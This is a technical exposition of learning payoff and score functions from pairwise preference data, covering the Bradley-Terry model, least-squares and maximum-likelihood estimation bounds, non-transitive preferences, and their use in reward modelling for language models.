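# Learning payoff functions from pairwise preferences: least-squares estimation and the limits of the Bradley-Terry model

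## Pairwise comparisons, payoff functions and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people like from the choices they make. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two options. The judge may be a person or an AI system, and the options may be two wines, two search results or two answers from a chatbot. A learner uses these choices to build a function that predicts new choices. The function can then guide a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each option in each context. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability.

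The function can be a payoff function, which returns one number for a pair of options, or a scoring function, which gives each option its own number. The Bradley-Terry model, the best-known scoring method, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is preferred to the other.

### From one label to a table of payoffs

Each record holds a prompt x (the context), two answers a and b, and a label, which is +1 if the judge preferred a and -1 if the judge preferred b. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) work with records of this kind in *Beyond Pessimism*, where the label is a noisy human preference.

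The labels are noisy because the same judge may choose differently on another day and different judges may disagree. The learner therefore estimates the preference probability P(x,a,b), the chance that a judge prefers a to b in context x, rather than trying to explain each label. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. Swapping the answers gives the complement, P(x,b,a) = 1 - P(x,a,b), and an answer compared with itself gets 1/2. Some studies let judges declare a tie. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes one way to handle ties, which is to give each option half a point. On average, this is equivalent to choosing the winner by coin toss.

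The payoff is the same information on a different scale:

g(x,a,b) = 2P(x,a,b) - 1

The payoff runs from -1 (b always wins) through 0 (an even match) to 1 (a always wins). This rescaling of P, the probability that a wins, is convenient because it makes the payoff equal the average label. A label is +1 with probability P and -1 with probability 1 - P, so the average is P - (1 - P) = 2P - 1. Each label is therefore the payoff plus an error that averages zero, which is why a learner can estimate payoffs by ordinary regression.

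Swapping the options flips the sign, so g(x,a,b) = -g(x,b,a), a property called skew-symmetry. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) uses this scale and explains in a footnote that it makes the arguments considerably simpler. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) uses the same scale for the same problem and calls it the zero-sum representation, because whatever one option gains the other loses.

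Take three answers A, B and C to one prompt, with the following payoffs for the row answer against the column answer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| **B** | -0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **C** | -0.88 | -0.6 | 0 |

The 0.6 in the first row means that judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8. Each entry below the diagonal is the negative of the matching entry above it, so three numbers determine the whole table. For n answers the count is n(n-1)/2, or 4,950 for a hundred answers.

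### Scores and the Bradley-Terry formula

A score, which the machine-learning literature usually calls a reward, is one number r(x,a) for each option, whatever the option meets. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that scores of this kind determine every preference probability through the logistic function:

P(x,a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2. As the gap grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, about 1.39. Then exp(-ln 4) = 1/4, and P = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The payoff is 2 × 0.8 - 1 = 0.6, the entry in the table.

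The rest of the table also comes from scores. Let C have score 0, B have ln 4 and A have 2 ln 4. The gap between B and C is the same as the gap between A and B, so the payoff is again 0.6. The gap between A and C is 2 ln 4 = ln 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, about 0.94, and a payoff of 0.88. Odds multiply along the chain, so odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C give 16 to 1 for A over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the converse also holds, so requiring odds to multiply in this way for every three options implies the Bradley-Terry model.

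Adding 100 to all three scores leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the old scores from the new ones. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the usual remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one option's score to zero. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the learner can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any of the probabilities. A score of 3 for an answer about cooking and 2 for an answer about tax law then gives no reason to call the first answer better. Doubling the scores, however, changes the gap from ln 4 to ln 16 and the probability from 0.8 to 0.94, so the data do determine the scale.

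Because only differences between scores matter, the model needs just n - 1 numbers for n options. For a hundred answers that is 99 numbers, whereas the full table of pairs needs 4,950. The model can also estimate preferences for pairs that were never compared. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analysed a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, none of them between versions 3 and 4. He used strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, so an option's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. The fitted strengths of versions 3 and 4 were 0.229 and 0.143, which implies a 62% chance that a taster would prefer version 3. A learner that estimates each payoff separately would have no estimate for this pair. Whether the 62% is credible depends on whether scores really do govern the tasters' choices.

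### Where the methods come from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that an observer's reaction to each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers the specimen that produces the stronger reaction. He calculated distances between specimens on a scale from the share of judgments in favour of each. He defined the scale so that the reactions follow a normal distribution, so the simplest version of his law is the Bradley-Terry formula with the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

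The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first introduced the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and the model was named after them. Bradley came to the problem through taste tests, and in one of their early examples two tasters compare pork roasts from pigs fed three different diets.

Computer scientists took up comparisons to study how to choose well while still learning. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Their main example is a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page and treats the user's clicks as a vote. They assumed that the options have an order from best to worst and that the winning probabilities grow along it with some regularity. The Bradley-Terry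 formula is one special case. Later work on dueling bandits, as the field is known, dropped even the assumption of an order. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that it is then far less obvious what "the best option" means.

The route to language models runs through reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea of learning the reward from comparisons to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which behaviour they preferred, taking three to five seconds over the average pair. A network gave a reward to each moment,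 the sum over a clip served as the clip's score, and the Bradley-Terry formula linked the scores to the choices. Between half an hour and five hours of human time were enough for most of the original tasks. (The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better, and the bare formula puts the chance of such a slip near zero.)

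Developers of language models then replaced the clips with a prompt and two answers. They made the score a function of the prompt and one answer, which let them rate answers no judge had seen. In 2024, Munos and colleagues instead trained a model that takes both answers together and returns a preference probability. Zhang and colleagues estimate the payoff of each pair by least squares, then compute a policy as an equilibrium of the two-player game with those payoffs.

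### Why judges compare instead of rating

Ratings can show how much better one answer is than another, while a comparison shows at most which is better. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both ways. When they rated on a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rank correlation with the group's consensus ranking was between 0.71 and 0.87 for ratings and between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons, a modest improvement. The experts' habits still differed when they made comparisons, as some never declared a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases.

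*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its eight participants worked faster and agreed with one another more when they compared captions than when they rated them. The researchers first converted each participant's ratings into the comparisons they imply, so the difference in agreement is not merely due to ratings having five options and comparisons two.

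Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how much accuracy is lost by collecting comparisons instead of ratings. They proved that, under models of the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry kind, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate with both, apart from a constant factor. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy a single judgment is, not on the amount of data. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which ratings were often much noisier than comparisons. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough. The theory assumes that each item has a true score, so it cannot be used to test whether such scores exist.

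People can compare two language model answers without having a calibrated scale in mind. This is the usual practical argument for pairwise comparisons, and *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) repeats it. But comparisons can still be difficult. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that when judging code, someone who cannot read the programming language may fall back on style. Long factual answers and mathematics raise similar problems for both human and AI judges.

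### Which functions, and which loss

If there is only one prompt with three possible answers, a learner can collect a hundred comparisons of each pair and count how often each answer is preferred. With millions of prompts, the same pair of answers rarely appears twice, so the learner must use comparisons of some pairs to estimate preferences for others. It does this by choosing its estimate from a fixed set of candidate functions, called the function class. In practice, this class is often the set of functions that a neural network with a given architecture can compute as its weights vary.

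A toy class that allows each of the three payoffs g(A,B), g(B,C) and g(A,C) to be -0.6, 0 or 0.6 contains 27 possible tables. The table above is not among them, because its third payoff is 0.88. If that table is the truth, the class is misspecified, and the learner cannot recover the table with any amount of data. Theorists routinely assume realizability, meaning that the true function is in the class. Zhang and colleagues assume it for the payoff function, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) does the same for the preference probability.

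Now suppose the judges behave differently. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with probability 0.8:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | -0.6 |
| **B** | -0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.6 | -0.6 | 0 |

This rock-paper-scissors pattern is called a cycle, or a non-transitive preference. The toy class contains this table, but no ranking fits it, because whichever answer is ranked first, judges prefer another answer to it four times out of five.

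To pick a function from the chosen class, the learner uses a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label, and selects the function with the smallest total loss. Suppose the prediction for a pair is a payoff of 0.6, or equivalently a probability of 0.8 that the label is +1. Squared loss is the squared difference between payoff and label, which is 0.16 if the label is +1 and 2.56 if it is -1. Logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the observed label, which is 0.22 if the label is +1 and 1.61 if it is -1.

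The function class and the loss are separate choices. Christiano and colleagues fit scores with the logistic loss, which is what most people mean by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Munos and colleagues keep that loss but let the function take both answers as input. Zhang and colleagues use squared loss on a class of payoff functions. The remaining combination, converting score gaps into payoffs and fitting those by least squares, is also possible. The effects of the two choices are easy to confuse, but if the class excludes the true payoff table, changing the loss cannot recover it.

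## Estimating a payoff function by least squares

Estimating a payoff function by least squares takes three steps:

1. Code each label as +1 or -1, as in the previous section.
2. Allow only skew-symmetric functions in the class, or enter every comparison twice, once in each order.
3. Choose the function g in the class that minimises the sum of (g(x,a,b) - label)² over all records.

Some datasets use 1 and 0 as labels. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, fit such labels by least squares, which estimates a preference probability instead of a payoff. Doubling a 0/1 label and subtracting one gives the 1/−1 coding used here, so squared errors in the payoff are four times those in the probability.

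A designer can build skew-symmetry into the class. Take any function h of two answers and set

g(x,a,b) = (h(x,a,b) - h(x,b,a)) / 2

Swapping a and b flips the sign of g for any h. Chen and colleagues build in the equivalent condition that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1.

Entering each comparison twice encourages h, on the training pairs, to change sign when the answers swap, but does not guarantee this on new pairs. A record of a against b with label +1 is entered again as b against a with label -1. Any h is the sum of a part s that changes sign when the answers swap and a part t that stays the same. The two squared errors add up to 2(s - label)² + 2t², so the learner fits s to the label as before, and any nonzero t raises the loss. The duplicates add no information, so 5,000 judgments entered twice still count as 5,000 in every error formula below.

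### Why the minimiser targets the true payoff

Write g* for the true payoff. Because a label is g* plus noise that averages zero, the cross term also averages zero when we square the gap between a prediction g and the label, which leaves

average of (g - label)² = (g - g*)² + (1 - g*²)

The last term is the variance of the label. It is simple because the square of a +1 or -1 label is always 1. If the true payoff is 0.6, the average loss is 0.64 for a prediction of 0.6, 0.65 for a prediction of 0.5, and 1 for a prediction of 0. No prediction has an average loss below 0.64, because judges are noisy.

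The loss above this floor, called the excess loss, is exactly the squared distance from the truth. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove the general version, in which the best predictor under squared loss is the conditional mean of the label given the context and the pair. For labels of +1 and -1, that mean is the payoff. The argument uses only the mean of the label, so it also covers ties coded as 0. (The logistic loss has the same target when the class places no constraint on the probabilities.)

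### One pair, then many

If the class allows any payoff for each pair, the minimiser for a pair is the average of its labels. If judges prefer a to b in 80 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is (80 - 20)/100 = 0.6. The standard deviation of one label is √(1 - 0.36) = 0.8, so the standard error of the average is 0.8/√100 = 0.08. A 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, or from 0.72 to 0.88 as a preference probability.

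At this precision, a full table for a hundred answers to one prompt would take 495,000 comparisons. If a learner spreads n comparisons evenly over d pairs, each with an unknown payoff, then each pair gets n/d comparisons and the average squared error is at most d/n. In a class where one comparison gives information about many pairs, the size of the class plays the role of d.

### A guarantee for a finite class

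Let the class G contain |G| functions, one of which is g*, and let n be the number of comparisons. Assume that each record is an independent draw from the comparison distribution. Let D(g) be the average of (g - g*)² over that distribution. We want to show that D is small for the function that least squares picks.

For one record, compare the loss of a candidate g with the loss of the truth:

Z = (g - label)² - (g* - label)² = (g - g*)(g + g* - 2 × label)

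From the previous calculation, the mean of Z is D(g). We also need to bound its variance. For a given pair, the second bracket is (g - g*) + 2(g* - label), and the average of its square is (g - g*)² + 4(1 - g*²), which is at most 16/3 when payoffs lie between -1 and 1. The variance of Z is therefore at most 16/3 times its mean, D(g).

Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sample average of bounded, independent quantities can fall below its mean, and the limit is tighter when their variance is small. Z lies between -4 and 4, so it can fall at most 8 below its mean. Allow each function a failure probability of δ/|G|. By the union bound, which says that the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, all |G| inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 - δ. Writing L for the natural logarithm of |G|/δ, they read

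D(g) - (average of Z in the data) ≤ √((32/3) × D(g) × L/n) + 8L/(3n)

Now apply this to the function that least squares picked. Its total loss is no larger than that of g*, because g* was also a candidate, so its average Z in the data is zero or negative. We can drop that term, which leaves D on both sides:

D ≤ √(D × 32L/(3n)) + 8L/(3n)

The square root of a product is at most half the sum of its factors, so the root is at most D/2 + 16L/(3n). Moving D/2 to the left and doubling gives the result:

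D ≤ 16 × log(|G|/δ) / n

With a million functions, 10,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm is that of 20 million, or 16.8, so the bound is 16 × 16.8/10,000, or about 0.027. Its square root gives a typical payoff error of 0.16, which corresponds to an error of 0.08 in the preference probability. The constants in such bounds are usually larger than necessary, so the bounds are more useful for showing how the error changes with the amount of data and the size of the class. Doubling the comparisons halves the bound, while enlarging the class from a million functions to a billion raises it by only 41%.

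Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate differently. They first show that on the pairs in the dataset, the squared differences between the estimate and the truth sum to at most 8 log(|G|/δ), however many comparisons there are. This step bounds only the error from noise in the labels and would hold for any fixed list of pairs. They then use Bernstein's inequality to extend the result to new pairs from the same distribution. Their constants add up to about 43 instead of 16, but their proof also covers unbounded labels, as long as large errors are rare enough.

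### Why the rate is 1/n

Hoeffding's inequality, which is more familiar, uses only the range of Z, not its variance. In the same example it gives a bound of 0.23 instead of 0.027. Because this bound shrinks like 1/√n, reaching 0.027 would take about 740,000 comparisons. Foster and Rakhlin call 1/√n the slow rate and note that it is the best possible for losses in general.

Squared loss does better because the difference in loss between g and the true function g* becomes less noisy as g approaches g*. Two nearly equal predictions have nearly equal losses on every record, whatever the label. Suppose D(g) is 0.01. Then the loss of g exceeds that of g* by 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is at most 0.23. After about 530 comparisons, the expected difference is as large as the standard error of the average difference. If the standard deviation stayed at 2.3 instead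 of shrinking with D, this would take about 53,000 comparisons.

The 1/n rate applies to the squared error, so the error in the payoff itself shrinks like 1/√n, as the standard error did for a single pair.

### From finite to infinite classes

A class with adjustable weights contains infinitely many functions, so log|G| is infinite, but many of those functions are nearly identical. The covering number at resolution ε is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some member of the set on every input. Changing a prediction by ε changes the squared loss by at most about 4ε, so with ε = 1/n, replacing a function with a nearby member of the set adds an error of order 1/n, which is no worse than the rate already obtained. Chen and colleagues use this resolution, where n is the number of rounds of data collection.

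If the payoff is a weighted sum of ten features, and the weight and feature vectors each have length at most 1, a standard bound on the covering number at resolution ε is (1 + 2/ε)^10. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 1/10,000, the logarithm of this bound is about 99, whereas the logarithm of a million is 13.8. In general, the logarithm grows like the number of weights times log n, so the guarantee is close to the d/n of the unconstrained table, except that d is now the number of weights instead of the number of pairs. A large neural network usually has too many weights for the bound to be useful, even when the network predicts well.

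Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise, instead of relying on a count. Each compared pair is randomly labeled +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the complexity is how closely the best function in the class can follow these labels. The more closely a class can fit them, the more data it needs. Computed over the whole class, this measure usually gives only the slow rate. A local version, computed only over functions near the true one, gives the fast rate.

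### Cycles leave the guarantee intact

The derivation above does not require transitivity, which is a relation among three pairs. It treats the pair in each record separately and then averages over records, so the payoffs of different pairs need not be consistent with one another. It assumes only that the mean label for a pair is its payoff, the records are independent, the payoffs are bounded and the function class contains the true payoff function.

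The toy class from the previous section, in which each of three payoffs can be -0.6, 0 or 0.6, shows this at work. Suppose the judges have cyclic preferences and compare each pair a hundred times. The total squared losses might be:

| Pair | Wins for the first answer | Loss at -0.6 | Loss at 0 | Loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80 | 208.0 | 100 | 64.0 |
| B against C | 77 | 200.8 | 100 | 71.2 |
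| A against C | 18 | 59.2 | 100 | 212.8 |

Without any special treatment of cycles, least squares selects the table in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which has the smallest total loss, 194.4. The best table without a cycle makes B and C even and has a total loss of 223.2.

Even if a researcher were sure that there were no cycles, ruling them out in advance would help very little in this class. Only two of the 27 tables are cycles, and removing them lowers log|G| from 3.30 to 3.22. Skew-symmetry reduces log|G| much more. If the payoff of B against A could differ from minus the payoff of A against B, the class would contain 729 tables and log|G| would be twice as large.

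Even skew-symmetry is unnecessary for the proof and only reduces the amount of data needed. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, run the same regression on each player's rewards in games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Some papers on preference learning assume a best option; Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that some policy beats or ties every other. They use that assumption to define how much a learner loses by not playing the best policy, but their regression step would work without it.

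### Where the guarantee stops

The bound applies to the squared error averaged over the comparison distribution, so it can hold even when the estimate for a rare pair is completely wrong. Suppose one pair makes up a thousandth of the comparisons. If its estimate is -1 and the truth is 1, the squared error is 4, the largest possible. This adds only 0.004 to the average, well within the bound of 0.027 from the example. Such errors matter when a learner uses the estimate to train a policy, because the policy may favour answers that the dataset rarely includes.

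Zhang and colleagues use a ratio to bound how much larger the squared error on a given pair can be than the average over the data. They divide the squared difference between two functions in the class on that pair by the functions' average squared difference over the data, and take the largest value over all such pairs of functions. If this value is 5, the squared error on the pair is at most 5 × 0.027, or about 0.13. In an unconstrained table, two functions can differ on one pair and agree on all others, so the ratio for the one-in-a-thousand pair is 1,000 and the bound is useless. A class with few weights can have much smaller ratios, because functions that disagree on a rare pair must usually disagree on common ones too.

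Realizability is harder to check. The proof used it only to show that the chosen function fits the data at least as well as g*, which holds because g* is among the candidates. If g* is outside the class, least squares approaches the function in the class with the smallest D, an approximation error that no amount of data removes. In the first table of the previous section, the payoff of A against C was 0.88, and the closest value in the toy class is 0.6, so the squared error on this pair is 0.28², or 0.078. If a third of the comparisons involve this pair, the average error never falls below 0.026, which is nearly the whole error bound for a million functions and 10,000 comparisons.

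Without realizability, the rate may also be slower. The general guarantee for least squares over a finite class falls back to 1/√n, although Foster and Rakhlin note that a different algorithm keeps the 1/n rate relative to the best function in the class. The usual remedy is a larger class, which requires relatively few extra comparisons because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. Going from a million functions to a billion takes 41% more comparisons for the same bound, which is worthwhile if the original class was badly wrong.

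The comparisons may also fail to be independent. If one judge with unusual tastes supplies many of the labels, the effective number of comparisons is smaller than n. If the learner chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, the records no longer come from one fixed distribution, and the proof needs tools from online regression.

### Tables that share only a ranking

Statisticians have studied least squares for a fixed set of options, using models that are less restrictive than one score per option but more restrictive than a separate payoff for every pair. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume a ranking of the options but no scores. Their condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if a ranks above b, then a beats any third option c at least as often as b does. Every table of Bradley-Terry win probabilities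 meets this condition.

The same is true of many tables that no scores can produce. Suppose the higher-ranked option wins each comparison with probability 0.9. If A ranks above B and B above C, the Bradley-Terry model requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 9 to 1.

Replacing the logistic curve with another one does not always help. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars. Car 1 has a payoff of 0.5 against car 2, car 3 has 0.25 against car 4, car 1 has 0.75 against car 3, and car 2 has 1 against car 4. In any model where the chance of winning depends on the score gap and never falls as the gap grows, the first two payoffs imply that r(1) - r(2) is larger than r(3) - r(4). Adding r(2) - r(3) to both sides shows that r(1) - r(3) is larger than r(2) - r(4), so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but its payoff is lower (0.75 versus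 1). Buyers could have these preferences if they usually judge by comfort but always choose the more economical car when the difference in fuel use is large. Shah and colleagues prove that some tables of this kind stay a fixed distance from every score model, however many options there are.

Their main result assumes m options and one comparison of each pair. Among all tables that satisfy the condition under some ranking, they choose the one that fits the comparisons best by least squares. With high probability, its average squared error is at most of order log²(m)/m, and no method can do better than order 1/m in the worst case. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model, when it is true, also gives an error of order 1/m. Assuming only a ranking instead of scores therefore increases the error by at most a factor of order log²(m).

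This agrees with the earlier rule of unknowns divided by comparisons, since there are about m²/2 comparisons and the class behaves as if it had about m unknowns. These unknowns appear in the proof of the lower bound, which makes every option certain to beat all those more than one place below it. The m - 1 payoffs between neighbours can still take any value from 0 to 1, and the data contain only one label for each. For the upper bound, Shah and colleagues use covering numbers. The unknown ranking contributes the logarithm of m!, which is at most m log m. Once the ranking is fixed, payoffs can only rise along each row and fall down each column, and tables with this shape have small covers.

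Weaker forms of transitivity give no such benefit. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if a wins at least half the time against b, and b does so against c, then a does so against c. This rules out cycles but does not limit the size of the payoffs. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error then does not shrink as m grows, just as with no assumption. They set many pairs to be exactly even, which leaves at least m²/8 others free to take any non-negative payoff, with one label for each. Ruling out cycles is therefore of little use for estimating payoffs. Stronger transitivity reduces the error because it also requires payoffs to grow along the ranking.

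If each pair enters the data only with probability p, the error grows by a factor of 1/p. Labeling every missing pair 0 and dividing the observed labels by p keeps the average label equal to the payoff.

The exact least-squares problem is hard to solve because the learner would have to search over m! rankings, and Shah and colleagues suspected that no fast algorithm for it exists. Finding a ranking first, by minimising the number of comparisons that contradict it, can fail. Suppose the options form three equal groups. Groups 1 and 2 are even with each other, group 1 always beats group 3, and group 2 beats group 3 three times out of four. Group 1 should rank above group 2, but the learner can only tell this from their results against group 3, not from the comparisons between them.

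Singular value thresholding is a fast alternative. It breaks the table of labels into simple patterns, shrinks the strong ones and discards the weak ones as noise. Shah and colleagues proved that its worst-case error is of order 1/√m. In their simulations where the higher-ranked option won every comparison with probability 0.9, the method's error kept falling as the number of options grew, while the error of a fitted Thurstone model stayed roughly constant.

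Later researchers narrowed the gap between fast algorithms and the statistical limit. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) began this work, and Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023) describe its progress in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*. On the scale used here, the error of the best fast methods fell from order m^(-1/2) to m^(-3/4) and then to about m^(-5/6). The statistical limit is 1/m. For a thousand options, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three errors are 0.032, 0.0056 and 0.0032, and the limit is 0.001. Pilliat and colleagues reach the m^(-5/6) rate by comparing options mainly through the opponents that best separate them, which is the kind of information the three-group example requires.

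Whether a fast algorithm could reach 1/m was still open in 2023. *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) gives evidence that fast algorithms fall short of the statistical limit in seriation, a related problem of recovering a hidden order. This makes it more plausible that no fast algorithm can reach 1/m here, but does not prove it.

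All of these methods still assume a ranking. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, drop that assumption and assume instead that a modest number of patterns explains most of the table of log-odds. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the table contains only differences between scores. Lee and Chen fit the table by maximum likelihood instead of least squares, and a fast algorithm finds the optimum. For a fixed level of complexity and one comparison per pair, their squared error is of order 1/√m, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate over the whole class. Allowing cycles does slow the rate here, from the 1/m available when a ranking exists, because the class is larger.

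The tradeoff can be worthwhile. Lee and Chen tested the method on professional tennis and on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one style of play can counter another. In their best predictive model for StarCraft II, more than 70% of the triples of players violated strong stochastic transitivity. Some of those triples may still have a clear order from best to worst, since a triple can violate the strong condition without forming a cycle.

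## Fitting the Bradley-Terry model, and how it differs from least squares

To fit a Bradley-Terry model, a learner picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it also takes three steps:

1. Assign a score to each option, or choose a class of functions r(x,a) that compute one.
2. For each record, take the gap d = r(x,a) - r(x,b) and the loss log(1 + exp(-label × d)), which is the logistic loss written in terms of the gap.
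3. Minimise the total loss, holding one score at zero because the loss depends only on gaps.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the Bradley-Terry model as logistic regression on score differences. When the score is a weighted sum of features, ordinary logistic regression software can fit the model.

Let w be 1 if a won and 0 if it lost, and let P be the predicted probability that a wins. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is P - w, so a gradient descent step raises a's score and lowers b's in proportion to w - P. On the payoff scale, w - P equals (label - g)/2, which is half the residual in least squares.

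Suppose judges compare three answers, with 100 comparisons per pair. A beats B 80 times, B beats C 80 times and A beats C 94 times. With all scores at 0, the model predicts 100 wins for each answer. A actually has 174, B has 100 and C has 26, so the summed corrections are 74, 0 and -74. With a step size of 0.01, the scores become 0.74, 0 and -0.74. The next step adds only 0.25 to A's score, and the scores eventually settle near 1.38, 0 and -1.38. The gradient is zero at that point, so each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

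### Two losses, two classes

Maximum likelihood does not require scores. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, present one algorithm in two versions, and both maximise the likelihood of the labels. In one version the candidates are score functions, which the logistic curve turns into probabilities. In the other they are general preference functions P(x,a,b). The table lists the four combinations of loss and class from the first section:

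| | One score per option | A payoff for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared loss** | Turn score gaps into payoffs and fit them to the labels | Least squares, as in the previous section (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Logistic loss** | Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood (Christiano and colleagues) | Maximum likelihood over preference functions (Munos and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) |

Minimizing either loss recovers the truth if the class contains it. For squared loss, the average excess over the lowest possible loss is the squared payoff error, as shown in the previous section. For logistic loss, the excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when they are equal. In an unconstrained table, both losses estimate each preference probability as the observed share of wins.

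The guarantee for limited data also has the same form. Take a finite class G that contains the true function. For each candidate, divide the probability it gives to the observed labels by the probability the true function gives to them, and take the square root. For one comparison, the average of this quantity is

√(P × P*) + √((1 - P)(1 - P*)) ≤ 1 - (g - g*)²/8

where the starred quantities are the true ones. Because the records are independent, the averages multiply. Over n comparisons the result is at most (1 - D/8)^n, which is no more than exp(-nD/8), where D is again the average squared payoff error. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m. A candidate whose D exceeds 8 log(|G|/δ)/n therefore has a chance below δ/|G| of fitting the labels as well as the truth does. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 - δ no such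 candidate does. The maximum-likelihood choice always fits at least as well as the truth, so

D ≤ 8 × log(|G|/δ) / n

The least-squares proof gave 16 in place of 8, but this difference comes from the proofs and is no reason to prefer either loss.

Logistic loss and squared loss weight errors differently when the model class is too restricted to fit every pair. A small error in a probability increases logistic loss about 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5, but increases squared loss equally at both.

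The two losses also differ in how easily they can be minimised over scores. Suppose an option wins despite a gap of -6, which gives it a predicted chance of 0.25%. The gradient of the logistic loss has size 0.9975, close to its maximum. The gradient of the squared payoff error has size only 0.02, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so a learner that starts with badly wrong scores may hardly correct them. The logistic loss is also convex in the gap, so when scores are weighted sums of features, any local minimum is global. However, a single mislabelled comparison can strongly affect the scores under the logistic loss.

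### What scores buy

Because the model has only n - 1 free parameters, comparisons of some pairs improve the estimates for others. Suppose judges compare A with B a hundred times and B with C a hundred times, but never compare A with C. A beats B 80 times, and B beats C 80 times. The standard error of a gap estimated from m comparisons is 1/√(m × P(1 - P)), or 0.25 for each pair. The two errors are independent, so the gap between A and C, 2.77, has a standard error of 0.35. This gap implies that A beats C with probability 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.020. Estimating that probability from a hundred direct comparisons of A with C would have given a standard error of 0.024.

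This interval is reliable only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If preferences are cyclic and judges would choose A over C only a fifth of the time, the calculation still gives 0.94 ± 0.02. More comparisons of A with B and B with C would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Reward models for language models rely heavily on this kind of inference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two models. Their figures for the leaderboard cover 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, each answer usually appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The learner computes the score from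 an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, so that evidence about one answer carries over to similar ones.

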